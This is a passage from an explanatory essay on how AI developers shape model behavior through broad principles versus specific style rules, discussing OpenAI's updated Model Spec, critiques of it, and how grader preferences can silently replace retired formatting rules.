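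No list of style rules can cover both a frightened parent and a cardiologist in a hurry, but a capable model that understands what each of them needs can write differently for each. Some of the evidence on training also supports this. Meta's rubrics improved when a few general standards replaced long lists of content. At Anthropic, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over to new situations better than training it on copies of the test.

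The drawback is that the model has to settle more questions itself. When a user reports chest tightness, care could mean telling them to go to the hospital at once, or asking a few calm questions first. Respect for human agency could mean explaining the risk and letting them decide. Worked examples can narrow the choice, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the change in behavior may be modest. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles.

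A model still has a style after its developer retires a style rule. If the developer trains it with a judge that favors headings and bullets, as four of Soumik's five judges did, that preference will replace the written rule, and nobody will be able to look it up. That may be tolerable for formatting, where a bad choice wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. A bad guess about when to send someone to the hospital does far more harm, which is a strong reason to keep that instruction specific. OpenAI seems to have divided its guidance roughly this way, since the new Spec drops most of the advice on style but keeps firm boundaries on safety.
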